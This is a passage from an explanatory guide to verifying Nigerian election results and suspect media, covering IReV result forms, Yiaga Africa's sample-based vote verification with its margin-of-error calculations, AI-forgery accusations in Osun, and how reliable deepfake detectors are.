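Ohaegbu's own transcription also doesn't add up. He listed 17 votes for the Action Democratic Party, eight for the Allied Peoples Movement and 71 for the Peoples Democratic Party (PDP), with 211 valid votes in all. Adding 121 for the APC brings the total to 217, six too many even without any votes for the ADC. He may have misread one of the other scores, or the form may contain a second error. INEC's statement gives only the APC's score, so it can't explain the discrepancy. Reading every row of the form on IReV would settle it.

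The evidence strongly supports INEC's account of where the 1,219 came from, but it is much less informative about other forms from the same election. Amupitan (2026), in *Speech by the Chairman, Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC)*, mentioned "a few other cases where there were alterations". INEC said in its statement that officials had cross-checked the other forms people had questioned online and found them correct, but it did not list them. Nwokwu, in *FCT Polls*, reported that Andrew Mamedu, the country director of the charity ActionAid, said his organisation had observed tampering and that a number of result sheets were altered. An innocent explanation at one polling unit does not answer that complaint. INEC could have answered it more convincingly by publishing the other forms and explaining each correction.

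### Asking someone who was there

If the forms and figures leave doubt, someone who was at the count may resolve it. When an X user said a ward in Ihiala, in Anambra, had no result sheets, fact-checkers asked an observer, Chimezie Nebolisa, and a Premium Times reporter. Nebolisa said the sheets had arrived late. The reporter said there had been no such report, which is weaker evidence because a reporter can miss an incident. Dubawa's *#AnambraDecides2025* (2025) describes how the fact-checkers then found the unit's results on IReV.

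In the Ila case, the assistant electoral officer told the coalition that the first count had contained an error, which staff had corrected on the spot. His word alone would not have been enough, because INEC was the body under suspicion. But the video attached to the accusation supported his account. It showed a member of the polling staff explaining the error and promising voters that nobody would alter the result.

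Agents of rival parties are especially useful witnesses. If the APC's agent and an opposition agent hold copies with the same figures, they are unlikely to have invented them together. A witness should be able to name the polling unit, say when the officer read out the result and, ideally, show a photograph taken at the time. Someone who heard the figure from a party WhatsApp group is only repeating the claim.

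### When IReV has no form, or an unreadable one

If the unit's form is missing from IReV, the right verdict is "unverified". Akwa reported in *#OsunDecides* that on election night in Osun, the number of forms on IReV stayed at 3,292 for almost two hours, so nobody could check the other 471 polling units there. Uploads had resumed by 11:42 p.m.

The ADC later alleged that someone had ordered INEC to stop uploading results when it became clear that the APC was losing. In News Central's *ADC Questions INEC Over Osun Result Upload Delay*, the party cites its own "intelligence report" and describes an interruption of nearly four hours, about twice as long as Akwa reported. The ADC was right to ask INEC for an explanation, but the pause alone cannot establish whether an order, a fault or a backlog caused it, or whether any particular result posted during those two hours was true.

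An unusable upload leads to the same verdict. Dubawa confirmed that in 2023 the IReV picture for one unit in Ado Ekiti showed a young woman in a room instead of a result form. That was evidence of a failure by the officer or the system, but it didn't show how the unit had voted. A blurred form may still be partly useful if the scores written in words are legible but the figures are not. In Osun, EveryVotes found six units where officers had uploaded the same sheet more than once, with no indication of which upload was current. A reader who finds two uploads with different figures for a unit can save both and ask INEC which one it used.

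Until a readable form appears, the best substitutes are copies from rival agents, a witness and the unit's number of registered voters. News Times reported that pictures of result sheets in Ekiti were already circulating when INEC began uploading at about 4:10 p.m. An early picture is not suspicious in itself, and anyone who saves it can compare it with a form that appears on IReV hours later. If nothing can confirm the figure, it is unverified, and it is sensible not to forward it.

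### The Osun accusation of AI-generated results

The best-known accusation that someone made election results with AI in Nigeria was never put through these checks. On the night of 15 August, while uploads were stalled, the APC's media director in Osun, Kola Olabisi, accused Accord of posting fake ward results on social media. The Guardian Nigeria's *Osun Decides* quotes his statement, in which he said that Accord politicians had "illegally enlisted the services of Artificial Intelligence" to produce the results and that the party had coordinated their publication. He also urged the police to make scapegoats of some of those responsible.

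In the published statement, Olabisi cited no example, ward or disputed figure. He mentioned "findings" but did not say how the APC had detected AI. Peoples Gazette's *Accord Party, Adeleke's supporters circulating AI-generated governorship results* (2026) called the results unverified and said it had contacted Accord for comment. Neither newspaper reproduced any of the posts, so readers had nothing to compare with an official form.

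The fact-checking coalition's two Osun records cover 16 claims, and none concerns an AI-made result. The only images that its detection tool flagged as computer-generated or digitally modified purported to show Donald Trump observing the election. The records are weak evidence that no AI-made results existed, because fact-checkers see only part of what circulates, especially on WhatsApp.

The posts could have been genuine, since ward collation was under way that evening and party agents receive copies of the ward forms. The posts could also have been honest tallies with mistakes, or inventions. Accord's victory does not show which they were, because a winning party can also spread false figures. The published coverage does not establish that anyone used AI to make a result in Osun.

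Part of Olabisi's complaint did not depend on AI. He argued that because only INEC may declare results, figures from any other source could be described as illegal. But repeating a score that an official has read aloud is different from declaring a winner. By his reasoning, Premium Times' correct report from Oyinlola's polling unit would also have been suspect.

OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Election Results Cause Misinformation in Osun State* then listed the accusation as an AI incident, on the grounds that the news article mentioned the use of AI and that misinformation had harmed the community. The entry's title presents the accusation as fact, although its summary says only that the APC had accused Accord supporters. Anyone who counts such entries to measure AI's effect on Nigerian elections will include at least one unproven allegation.

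The label can be wrong in other ways too. Before the same election, people claimed that a video of APC senator Francis Fadahunsi inciting a crowd against Accord members was AI-generated. CDD (2026) lists this among five false claims. Anyone who calls a result AI-made should have to show the post, name the ward or polling unit, and say which figure differs from the official form. Others could then check the accusation in a few minutes.

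### What AI adds to a forged result

Most of the false claims above needed no AI. Ahmad's list of states was plain text, and the form from Oyetola's ward was a real photograph with a false caption. In 2023 someone altered a chart from Premium Times' results page, changing the parties' votes and moving the PDP to the top. Ordinary image-editing software could have done that. The forger also wrote 5,000 where the newspaper's chart had 500,000, which helped fact-checkers expose the forgery.

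A tool that looks for AI-made images will not detect a false result written by hand on an official form. On the morning of the 2023 Kogi State governorship election, Yiaga Africa shared a photograph of a result sheet that had reportedly been filled in before voting began. It gave the APC 200 votes and three other parties two each (Peoples Gazette, 2023). Any result sheet filled in before voting begins must be false, because a polling unit has no result until people have voted.

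AI mainly makes it quick to produce convincing forgeries in large numbers. A forger could take unit names and voter numbers from INEC's lists, choose scores that add up, and generate hundreds of forms in different handwriting. The lists help a voter reject a form showing 700 votes at Aruaji, but a forger could also use them to keep the total below 611. Such forgeries weaken the arithmetic test and make a form's appearance almost worthless as evidence.

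Comparing a forged result with a readable form on IReV exposes a good forgery as quickly as a crude one, so a careful forger would choose polling units with no form on IReV. If uploads in January go at the pace of February's council vote, forms from as many as 12,000 units could still be missing on the afternoon after the presidential election.

Fact-checkers can look up one form in a few minutes, but they can't check several hundred in an evening. EveryVotes has asked INEC to publish IReV's contents as data that computers can read, with the time and version of every upload. Newsrooms and observers could then automatically compare a large batch of claimed results with the official ones and see at once which polling units had no form to compare.

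## Testing a declared total with a sample of polling units

Outsiders can't add up a state or national total until nearly all the forms are on IReV. On 1 March 2023, four days after the presidential vote, only 73% had been uploaded, according to Yiaga Africa's *Post-Election Statement on the 2023 Presidential Election* (2023). Yiaga Africa could still test INEC's figures because it had its own observers at 1,507 randomly chosen polling units.

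Yiaga Africa calls this method Process and Results Verification for Transparency (PRVT). Older reports call it a parallel vote tabulation (PVT) or a quick count. Observers in the Philippines devised it in the 1980s, and groups around the world have since used it more than 170 times, according to *Process and Results Verification for Transparency*, a National Democratic Institute (NDI) guide (Brothers, Brown and colleagues, 2023).

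### From the draw to the data centre

Statisticians sort INEC's list of polling units by area, then pick some at random from each area in proportion to the number there. In Edo State's 2024 governorship election, the sample covered all 18 local government areas, according to allAfrica's *Edo Governorship Election*. Nobody may swap a remote unit for one that is easier to reach, since people in remote places may vote differently. The group also has to keep the chosen units secret, because officials who knew which ones it was watching could behave well there and cheat elsewhere.

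Observers stay at one unit from set-up until the presiding officer announces the result. They note when voting opened, whether the BVAS worked, whether people could vote in secret and how the officer handled the count. At the end they copy down the unit's official figures and text them to a central database, as Peoples Gazette describes. They don't count ballots themselves or ask anyone how they voted.

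Brothers and colleagues say a group should turn these reports into an estimate only if nearly every sampled unit has reported and the voting and counting were broadly sound. If observers saw widespread cheating at the polling units, the group should publish that finding and withhold the estimate, because an accurate estimate of a falsified total would make the fraud look legitimate.

### The estimate and its margin of error

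A party's estimated share is its votes in all the sampled units divided by all the valid votes in those units. Another random draw would give a slightly different answer, and the margin of error measures how different it is likely to be. If every unit had the same number of voters, the formula would be:

margin of error = 1.96 × s ÷ √n

n is the number of sampled units and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the party's share in individual units typically lies from the average. Dividing s by √n gives the standard error, and multiplying the result by 1.96 gives the margin at the usual 95% confidence level.

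Suppose observers report from 300 units and the spread between units is 20 percentage points. The standard error is 20 ÷ √300, or about 1.2 points, and the margin is about 2.3. A party with 52% in the sample would have a range of 49.7% to 54.3%. If the observers repeated the exercise many times, about 19 in 20 of the ranges would contain the true share.

A sample of 300 polling units tests a declared total almost as well in a large state as in a small one, because the number of units in the whole state hardly affects precision. Halving the margin of error requires sampling four times as many units.

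Real polling units vary in size, which changes the calculation. Suppose a party wins 240 of 400 votes in one unit and 8 of 40 in another. Averaging the two percentages gives 40%, but the party actually has 248 of 440 votes, or 56%. The margin has to reflect the same difference in weight. Using the terms that Brothers and colleagues define, the standard formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √[ Σ(aᵢ − p·mᵢ)² ÷ (k(k − 1)·m̄²) ]

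For each unit, aᵢ is the party's votes and mᵢ is all valid votes. Across the sample, p is the party's share, m̄ is the average number of valid votes per unit, and k is the number of units. The expression in round brackets after the Σ is how many votes the party won above or below what a share of p would give it in that unit. A large unit with an unusual result therefore widens the margin more than a small one does.

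Stratified sampling, which sorts the units by area before the draw, usually narrows the margin. It gives each area its proper weight, so only differences between units within an area are left to chance. If the spread within areas in the example were 16 points instead of 20, the margin would fall from 2.3 to 1.8. To get this benefit, the analyst has to calculate the spread area by area, since the formula above treats the sample as a single group.

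No one knows the sample's exact margin of error before election night, because it depends on how people vote. Brothers and colleagues compare Ghana's 2012 election, where the margin of error for the leading candidate was 1.33 points, with Kenya's in 2013, where it was 2.68. The margin was wider in Kenya, where many polling stations had voted almost entirely for one candidate or the other.

### When Yiaga Africa publishes

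Yiaga Africa withholds its estimates until INEC has announced the result, because only INEC may declare one. Its *2023 Presidential Election Preliminary Press Statement* (2023), issued at 10 a.m. on the day after the vote, covered how the election had been conducted. Yiaga Africa released its estimates on 1 March.

Brothers and colleagues warn that if observers wait for the official result before publishing their estimate, it is hard to change the story once a declared winner is celebrating, and critics may accuse them of adjusting their figures to match the official ones. Publishing early could leave less time for rumours to spread, but it could also look like a challenge to the commission, and a mistake could discredit a genuine result. As a compromise, they suggest that the group announce that its estimate is finished without revealing it.

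In 2019, before INEC's declaration, Yiaga Africa said there would be no run-off and that no presidential candidate would get more than 55% of the vote. Such a statement doesn't reveal the winner, but it is enough to discredit a forged total that gives someone 65%. Without one, PRVT is little help against false totals before the declaration. Because Yiaga Africa's policy is to withhold each candidate's share until INEC has declared, a graphic that shows those shares with its logo before then is probably fake.

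### What the samples found in 2023 and in Osun

For the 2023 presidential election, Yiaga Africa sent 3,014 observers in pairs to 1,507 sampled polling units and received usable results from 1,453 of them. INEC's national figures fell within Yiaga Africa's estimated ranges, but INEC's figures for Rivers and Imo states did not.

| Election | Party | Yiaga Africa's range | INEC's figure | Inside the range? |
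|---|---|---|---|---|
| President 2023, national | APC | 34.4–37.4% | 36.6% | Yes |
| | PDP | 28.3–31.1% | 29.1% | Yes |
| | Labour Party | 24.2–28.4% | 25.4% | Yes |
| President 2023, Rivers | APC | 16.7–26.7% | 44.2% | No |
| | PDP | 15.7–28.7% | 16.9% | Yes |
| | Labour Party | 40.2–61.4% | 33.4% | No |
| President 2023, Imo | APC | 2.8–7.4% | 14.2% | No |
| | PDP | 3.4–8.0% | 6.5% | Yes |
| | Labour Party | 84.3–91.9% | 77.1% | No |
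| Osun governor 2026 | Accord | 50.3–54.0% | 51.9% | Yes |
| | APC | 43.0–46.8% | 45.2% | Yes |
| | ADC | 1.4–2.1% | 1.7% | Yes |

The ranges for single states are wide because the sample was designed for the whole country and averaged only about 41 polling units a state. Brothers and colleagues caution that national samples are generally not meant to judge particular regions. When several parties are compared in 37 places, a few official shares are also likely to fall just outside their ranges by chance. But in both states, the APC's official share exceeded the estimate by about four times the margin of error or more.

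Chance is therefore a poor explanation for a mismatch, but the mismatch alone can't show who changed what. For instance, INEC may cancel results after observers have recorded them. After the 2019 elections, NDI urged INEC to publish the locations of the many polling units it had cancelled.

Stronger evidence for Rivers comes from a source that did not depend on Yiaga Africa's observers. Premium Times spent weeks reading the forms on IReV for Obio/Akpor, a local government area where INEC had given Tinubu 80,239 votes and Obi 3,829. According to allAfrica's *AI, Civic Tech Are Changing Nigeria's Election Result Tracking Landscape* (2026), forms from 1,116 of the 1,211 units showed 17,158 votes for Tinubu and 73,311 for Obi. The missing forms can't explain Obi's lower official total, since they could only have added to his votes. Cancelled units could have lowered his total, but Tinubu would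 still have needed about 660 votes from each of the other 95 units to reach INEC's figure.

Premium Times also found apparent alterations on some of the forms, so its totals are not exact. If they are roughly right, Obi won Rivers with about 46% to Tinubu's 32%. That would put Obi's share within Yiaga Africa's range for him but leave Tinubu's above his, so Obio/Akpor probably accounts for much of the disagreement, but perhaps not all of it.

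The national estimate could still match INEC's figure because the two states are a small part of the country. If Yiaga Africa's central estimates for Rivers and Imo were correct, INEC credited Tinubu with roughly 160,000 votes too many there. That is about 0.7% of the national vote, too little to push his share outside a range three points wide, and far less than his lead of 1.8 million. A state's total can also matter because, to win, a candidate also needs at least a quarter of the votes in at least two-thirds of the states.

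The Osun governorship election was a clearer test. Yiaga Africa received reports from 289 of 300 sampled units, and every official vote share it checked fell within its estimated range, according to allAfrica's *INEC Results Fall Within Independent Projections* (2026). The ranges for Accord and the APC did not overlap, so the sample indicated Adeleke's victory independently of INEC's total.

Yiaga Africa concluded that nobody had significantly altered the results during collation, but its sample could have missed smaller changes. Someone could have moved up to about 15,000 votes from one leading party to the other and left both official shares inside their ranges. To turn a defeat into Adeleke's 66,252-vote win, they would have had to move more than 33,000 votes, which the sample would very probably have exposed.

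### ERAD 2.0 and the part AI plays

Yiaga Africa's other tool, the Election Result Analysis Dashboard (ERAD), collects individual polling units' results from the forms INEC has uploaded, adds them up and checks them for faults. The group launched it in 2022 with Channels Television, which showed the running totals in its election broadcasts, according to Yiaga Africa's *ERAD Report on electronic transmission of results* (2023). The European Union now funds it, according to EU-SDGN's *EU Delegation Visits EU-Funded Election Result Analysis Dashboard Centre in Ekiti*. TheCable's *‘Inconsistencies, unsigned sheets’ — YIAGA shares findings on e-transmission of election results* reported that ERAD found inconsistencies and unsigned sheets in the 2022 Ekiti and Osun elections.

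*Yiaga to deploy AI, PRVT to scrutinise governorship election results* (Eboesomi, 2026) reports the group's announcement that it would combine PRVT with the new ERAD 2.0 and "deploy AI" for the 2026 Osun election. In an account of the results for Premium Times, Eboesomi writes that ERAD tracked, aggregated and verified the uploaded forms, but does not attribute any particular step to AI. The PRVT estimate does not need AI, because it is calculated from observers' reports using the arithmetic above.

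Mundx Analytics, a Nigerian company that tracked about 97.7% of the Osun vote, has described its system in more detail. Its software identifies the polling unit, uses AI to read the handwritten figures, runs checks, flags anything abnormal and adds up the results. Each figure stays linked to its form, so a person can correct a misread digit. ERAD 2.0 may work in a similar way. EconoTimes' *Nigeria’s INEC Sets Human Checks for Election AI Ahead of 2027 Vote* reports that Yiaga Africa has also awarded 13 million naira to a proposed tool for verifying observers' reports, but the proposal doesn't show how well the tool would work.

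A dashboard built on IReV will include the figures from a false form in its total, even if its software reads every form correctly. PRVT observers separately record what the officer announced, so comparing their figures with the uploaded forms would show whether someone had changed a result between the announcement and the upload. If 300 randomly chosen forms all matched, it would be unlikely that more than about 1% of forms in the state differed. Publishing that comparison would strengthen both tools.

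### Where a sample can mislead

In a close race, the sample may not show who won. This happened in Osun in 2022, when INEC's figures matched Yiaga Africa's estimates but the leading candidates' ranges overlapped. Observers should then say that the official result is consistent with the sample, which is a weaker claim than that the declared winner won.

Missing reports can bias the estimate, and the margin of error does not include this bias. Voters at units without a signal, or where thugs have driven observers away, may vote differently from the rest. In Osun, 11 of 300 reports were missing. If the APC's share in those 11 units was 20 points higher than elsewhere, the estimate for the party was about 0.7 points too low. Brothers and colleagues ask for a response rate of essentially 100% and list many countries where observers have exceeded 98%. Yiaga Africa's 96% or 97% is good but leaves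 some room for such errors.

Larger gaps can make the method unusable. Yiaga Africa could not verify the outcome of Imo's November 2023 governorship election because of missing data and a high number of serious incidents, according to its *Results Verification Statement on the November 2023 Governorship Elections* (2023). The group asked INEC for a full audit.

PRVT also starts from the count announced at each polling unit. If a party has bought votes or stuffed the ballot box, the sample will reproduce the effect and may still match INEC's total. Yiaga Africa reported vote buying in Osun and said its match concerned only the adding up of results. It gave a similar verdict after June's Ekiti election. News Times' *Yiaga Africa validates Ekiti 2026 governorship results* (2026) reported that the totals agreed but that the group had found widespread vote buying and inconsistent turnout data.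 Observers can detect some of this at the units. In 2023 they found turnout above 100% in eight of the sampled units, which suggests roughly a thousand such units nationwide.

Finally, people will believe the estimate only if they trust the group that made it. A losing party may point to Yiaga Africa's foreign funding or its work with INEC. The group's best answer is that it has contradicted INEC over Rivers and Imo, and has declined to endorse a result when its data were poor. It could also publish the sampled units and their figures after each election, so that other statisticians could repeat the calculation.

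### Plans for January 2027

Yiaga Africa does not appear to have announced its sample size for 16 January. Its recent public work has focused on safeguards. allAfrica's *Yiaga Africa, Others Seek Safeguards Against Ai Election Manipulation* (2026) reported that the October forum it held with INEC and others called on INEC to publish rules for using AI in elections. Observers also want to examine IReV's upload metadata, which INEC's technology director has promised to keep intact, according to The Rio Times' *Nigeria Poll Body Pledges to Keep Vote Data* (2026).

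If the group again uses about 1,500 units, it should be able to test the national shares to within one or two points, as it did in 2023. It would be much less able to test the result in a single state. Sampling 300 units in each of the 36 states and the capital territory, as was done in Osun, would take 11,100 units and, with observers in pairs, more than 22,000 people. Extra samples in a few closely fought states would be more realistic, but they would have to be ready before the vote because observers must be present at the count.

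## Checking a suspect video, recording or photograph

Anyone can compare a claimed result with the form on IReV. A clip of a candidate or a crowd usually has no official original, so a fact-checker has to work out where it came from. That often settles the claim whether or not anyone used AI. A check can follow these steps:

1. Save the file and a screenshot of the post, with the account name, caption, web address and time. If it came by WhatsApp, ask the sender where they got it.
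2. Look for the earliest and longest copy by searching for words from the caption or the speech.
3. Pause the video at several points and run the still frames through a reverse image search, such as Google Lens, which finds similar pictures online.
4. Compare the place, date and people with news reports, maps and other footage of the same event.
5. Contact the person shown, and someone else who was there.
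6. If the question is still open, run detection software and treat its score as one more piece of evidence.

A clear answer at any step is enough. Saving the file comes first because posts disappear. When Dubawa checked a video of Senator Adams Oshiomhole in February 2026, the woman who posted it on TikTok had already deleted it. According to Dubawa's *Oshiomole lied, viral video not AI-generated*, the fact-checkers tested the fragments they could find. An early download also tends to keep more detail than a clip forwarded through several WhatsApp groups, because the app compresses videos.

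### Old footage after the Osun election

On 16 August 2026, the day after the Osun governorship election, the Nigerian Fact-checkers' Coalition checked three items that people were sharing as new and found that all three were old.

One was a video that supposedly showed Ademola Adeleke reacting to his victory. The coalition ran key frames through Google's reverse image search and found an earlier version that Premium Times and the Nigerian Tribune had posted in 2022. Dubawa reports that the footage showed the moment Adeleke won that year's election.

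The TikTok clip of a returning officer declaring Adeleke elected was also from 2022. A reverse image search found the old footage, and a keyword search confirmed the date. Professor Oluwatoyin Ogundipe announced the 2022 result, while Professor Joshua Ogunwole announced the 2026 one. A viewer could also have listened for the party's name, because Adeleke was the PDP's candidate in 2022 and Accord's in 2026.

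Both videos were genuine, so even a perfect AI detector would not have flagged them. The coalition rated them misleading because of their dates. The error did little harm because Adeleke had won again, but an old video of a declaration could do much more harm if the winner it showed had just lost, or if officials were still counting votes.

The third item was a photograph of Abdullahi Ganduje, a former APC chairman, supposedly arriving in Osun during collation. The coalition traced it to 30 March 2023, when Arewa Radio posted it on Facebook with a Hausa caption saying that Ganduje had returned to Kano that night. Someone who searched only in English might have missed the caption.

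An older copy proves that a picture is not new, but finding none proves much less, because search engines do not index every post and cannot search private WhatsApp groups. A newly generated AI image and a genuine photograph taken an hour ago will both have no older copy.

### Finding the unedited original

Cutting a recording can change its meaning, even without AI. One clip seemed to show Godswill Akpabio, the Senate president, announcing his resignation. Dubawa searched with a screenshot and found a longer version, lasting seven minutes and 44 seconds. In it, Akpabio was reading out a letter from another senator, Olubiyi Fadeyi Ajagunla, who was leaving the APC for the PDP.

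Visible cuts are a good reason to look for a longer version. In August 2026 Dubawa noticed that a clip of the Islamic cleric Ahmad Gumi was an edited reel, not a continuous recording. By 28 August the post had 8,400 likes and 3,700 shares.

Finding the original can also help explain a detector's result. In Dubawa's *Viral video of terrorists promoting Shari’a law, manipulated*, one tool rated a video 87% AI-generated. Dubawa then searched key frames and found that the footage had been online since November 2025 and that several news outlets had reported it as showing Boko Haram members executing women. Both findings can be right if someone altered real footage.

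Some AI-made clips begin as jokes. Dubawa describes slapstick videos of President Tinubu being led away by "Interpol" and fighting former president Olusegun Obasanjo. A joke can lose its context after being forwarded a few times, so the earliest post may be the only one that shows it was meant as comedy.

### Voice recordings

A voice note has no frames to search, so a checker can instead search other posts for distinctive phrases from the recording, ask who first shared the file, and compare the voice with known recordings of the supposed speaker.

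In May 2026, voice notes circulated in which Tinubu seemed to boast that he would win the election. In them, he also seemed to say that he had asked Peter Obi to step down and would worsen insecurity in the south-east, according to *How AI-generated voice of Tinubu and edited video of VDM*, a report in Nigerian Pidgin. Many people heard the notes in what looked like a video by VeryDarkMan, an activist with a large online following. Bayo Onanuga, a spokesman for the president, accused VeryDarkMan of sharing fake audio and said he should face the law.

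Dubawa compared the voice notes with Tinubu's Eid address and his speech at his party's primaries. Dubawa's *The truth behind VDM’s purported voice note linked to President Tinubu* also cites Premium Times, which reported that someone had used AI to tamper with the activist's original Instagram video, in which he had played a campaign clip of the president. Onanuga was therefore right that the audio was fake but wrong about who had put it there. He could have learned this by comparing the viral copy with the video on the activist's own account before calling for a prosecution.

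Nigeria had a similar dispute in 2023. Techpoint Africa's *How AI could disrupt Nigeria’s 2027 election* describes a recording that circulated a few days before the presidential vote, in which Atiku Abubakar and two other senior PDP politicians, Aminu Tambuwal and Ifeanyi Okowa, were allegedly planning to rig the election. Such a recording could be genuine, a splice of real words, a mimic's performance or an AI clone. Proving that the conversation never took place would rule out only the first.

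### Denials and witnesses

In August 2026 a widely shared Hausa post claimed that angry youths had beaten an imam in Sokoto State for telling people to vote for a "Muslim-Muslim" ticket, meaning a Muslim president and a Muslim vice-president. Dubawa's *Viral video of youth beating Sokoto Imam over Muslim-Muslim ticket, misleading* found that the video came from Sudan and that the accompanying image was AI-generated. The fact-checkers also asked the secretary of a Qur'anic scholars' association in Bodinga, Sokoto State, who said that nobody had assaulted a cleric. His answer mattered because an attack could have happened even though the pictures were false.

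A denial from the person shown is weaker evidence, because anyone in a damaging clip has a reason to disown it. In January 2026 a video seemed to show Florence Ajimobi, the widow of a former Oyo State governor, declaring political war on the PDP. Her office said that a "digital forensic review" had found AI-generated lip movements and speech, according to Arise News' *Florence Ajimobi Denies Viral 2027 War Video as AI Generated Political Deception*. She may well be right, but outsiders cannot treat the case as established without knowing who carried out the review, which file they examined and what they found.

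Official denials need the same scrutiny. In June 2026 the Defence Headquarters called a video of the Chief of Defence Staff fabricated, as allAfrica's *DHQ Debunks Viral Video Falsely Portraying Military Chiefs* (2026) reported. Later that month the Abuja police said a video of Peter Obi addressing officers was edited footage from 2024, when officers went to the Labour Party's headquarters during a leadership dispute, according to allAfrica's *FCT Police Debunk Altered Viral Video of Peter Obi, Order Investigation* (2026). The police statement is easier to test because a checker can look for footage of the earlier event it identifies.

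The most useful questions to ask someone who denies a clip are specific ones, such as where they were that day, whether they said any of the words on another occasion, and whether their staff have a full recording of the event. A politician who spoke at a public rally should usually be able to produce one.

### Campaign crowds

Lois Ugbede, an assistant editor at Dubawa, told the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that parties are already using inflated crowds to look popular (allAfrica, *Nigeria's Upcoming Election Marred by Rising AI Disinformation*, 2026).

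Some of the misleading crowd videos are real but show a different event. In November, posts said one video showed a rally for Atiku in south-western Nigeria, and a graphic in its corner gave details of his campaign. Africa Check's *Video of Nigeria's APM Event Falsely Shared As Rally* (2026) found that it came from a concert organised by supporters of Seyi Makinde, one of Atiku's rivals. Another video supposedly showed a crowd in Delta State chanting Obi's name while a senator campaigned for Atiku. It came from a PDP rally in 2023, according to Dubawa's *Video of crowd chanting ‘Obi’ during PDP campaign from 2023*.

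The best-known accusation about an AI-made crowd concerns Tinubu's rally in Plateau State on 14 November. The next day Dada Olusegun, one of his media aides, posted a picture of a huge crowd. allAfrica's *Tinubu's Aide Allegedly Shares Ai-Generated Image of Plateau Campaign Rally* (2026) reported that X users accused him of sharing an AI-generated image, and that some posted footage of empty seats at the venue. *Atiku mocks Tinubu presidency over alleged AI-Generated rally crowds* (Obi, 2026) reported that Atiku then mocked the presidency over the alleged fakes.

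The empty seats do not show whether AI produced the Plateau picture, because a stadium can be half empty an hour before a speech and full during it, and a camera can point at the emptiest stand. Better evidence would be the photographer's original file, or footage from the same position at about the same time. A gate, stand or roof that the real stadium does not have would also be strong evidence of fabrication. Without such evidence, the claim that AI produced the picture is unproven.

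In October, on the morning of its campaign rally in Kaduna, the APC had accused Atiku and the ADC of plotting to discredit the event with deepfake videos and counterfeit documents (Oduah, 2026, *APC-PCC accuses Atiku of using AI to discredit Kaduna campaign flag-off*). Atiku replied that he did not need AI to prove the APC's failings (Ukaibe, 2026, *Atiku Replies APC Says I Don’t Need AI Manipulation*). The APC's accusation was even harder to test because it concerned clips that did not exist yet. Such a warning may be sincere, but it also gives supporters a reason to reject any unflattering footage that appears later, including genuine footage.

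### How detection software works

Developers train a detector on thousands of files labelled as real or AI-made, until it finds patterns that separate the two. In a picture, it may pick up faint regularities that a generator leaves when it enlarges an image. In a video, it may pick up details that flicker from frame to frame or lips that do not match the sound. Audio detectors analyse how the frequencies in a voice change over time.

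The detector then gives each new file a score and flags those that score above a threshold someone has chosen. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files. The score is not necessarily the probability that a file is fake, even if the tool displays it as a percentage.

A detector learns its patterns from training files, so it may miss a fake from a newer generator. It may also misjudge genuine material unlike those files, such as a poor recording in a language that rarely appears in them.

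### How often detectors are wrong

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on material that people had actually encountered: 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media and of TrueMedia.org, a free detection site, had flagged as suspicious in 2024. To label each item, the team looked for its original source and for signs of AI, and left out items they could not classify.

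The detectors were measured by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine file. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Nine free, open-source detectors had AUCs between 0.87 and 1.00 on the data their developers used, but between 0.43 and 0.63 on the real-world material.

The best commercial tools did better. Chandra and colleagues tested 22 of them, in the versions available in December 2024.

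| Best commercial tool for | Accuracy | Share of fakes it caught | Share of its flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 78% | 77% | 77% |
| Audio | 89% | 84% | 89% |
| Images | 82% | 71% | 99% |

When the image tool flagged an image as fake, it was almost always right, but it missed 29% of the fakes. Judging by the video figures, the best tool wrongly flagged about one genuine video in five.

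The audio result probably overstates the software's accuracy. When the researchers could not trace a recording, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. The test therefore partly measured whether detectors agreed with each other. The researchers saw no alternative, because they considered it impossible to tell a highly skilled impersonator from an AI voice in an implausible recording.

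Several of the researchers' other findings matter for Nigeria. Extra training on some of the collected material greatly improved the open-source audio detectors, but their accuracy was still about 7% lower for other languages than for English, about 8% lower with background noise, and 18% lower with music. Music also made the detectors miss many more fakes, so adding a song can help a forger avoid detection.

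Video detectors had trouble when only some faces were fake, or when someone had altered an object, a body or a location. An inflated crowd or a changed banner at a rally could be a fake of this kind. The researchers removed images and videos without realistic human faces, so their figures don't cover forged result forms.

The language figure does not give separate error rates for Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin or Nigerian-accented English. The audio came from 42 languages, and English made up most of the whole collection. A detector could do well in French and badly in Hausa and still produce the same average.

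The study also gives no separate error rate for WhatsApp voice notes, but other research gives reason for caution. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), a July review of newer tests, cites one in which simple changes to a file's quality defeated most open-source detectors. WhatsApp's compression also changes quality, though not necessarily in the same way. In another test, on images that had fooled people, the best detectors did little better than guessing. Generators and some detectors have improved since 2024, so the percentages in the table may no longer be accurate.

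Before January, a newsroom can estimate how often a detector makes mistakes on the kind of audio its staff expect to check. They could record 100 genuine voice notes in the relevant languages and accents, send them through WhatsApp, and count how many the detector flags as fake. If it flags none, its true false-alarm rate for such recordings is probably below about 3%. If it flags 20, it is of little use for that work. Staff could then clone the voices of consenting colleagues, send those clips through WhatsApp too, and count how many the detector misses.

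### An illustrative calculation

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the clips it flags. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 clips, of which 50 are AI-made. A detector catches 80% of the AI-made clips and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

- It flags 40 of the 50 AI-made clips and misses 10.
- It wrongly flags 95 of the other 950.
- It flags 135 clips in all, of which only 40, or 30%, are AI-made.

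The false alarms outnumber the correct flags because so few of the clips are AI-made. With the error rates implied by the commercial video result above, the detector would flag roughly 240 clips, fewer than 40 of them AI-made.

The same calculation can be done with odds. Before the test, there is one AI-made clip for every 19 others. The detector is eight times as likely to flag an AI-made clip (80%) as another clip (10%). Multiplying the odds by eight means that the flagged clips include eight AI-made ones for every 19 others, which is again 30%.

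Earlier checks can change how likely a clip is to be AI-made before it reaches the detector. Suppose the newsroom first sets aside every clip it can trace to old footage or a longer original, and half of the remaining clips are AI-made. A flag from the same detector would then be right 89% of the time.

A second detector can also help. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, it would flag 32 of the 40 AI-made clips and about 10 of the 95 others. About 77% of the clips that both tools flagged would then be AI-made. The gain will probably be smaller, because developers often train detectors on similar material, which leads to similar mistakes.

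### Watermarks and signed origin records

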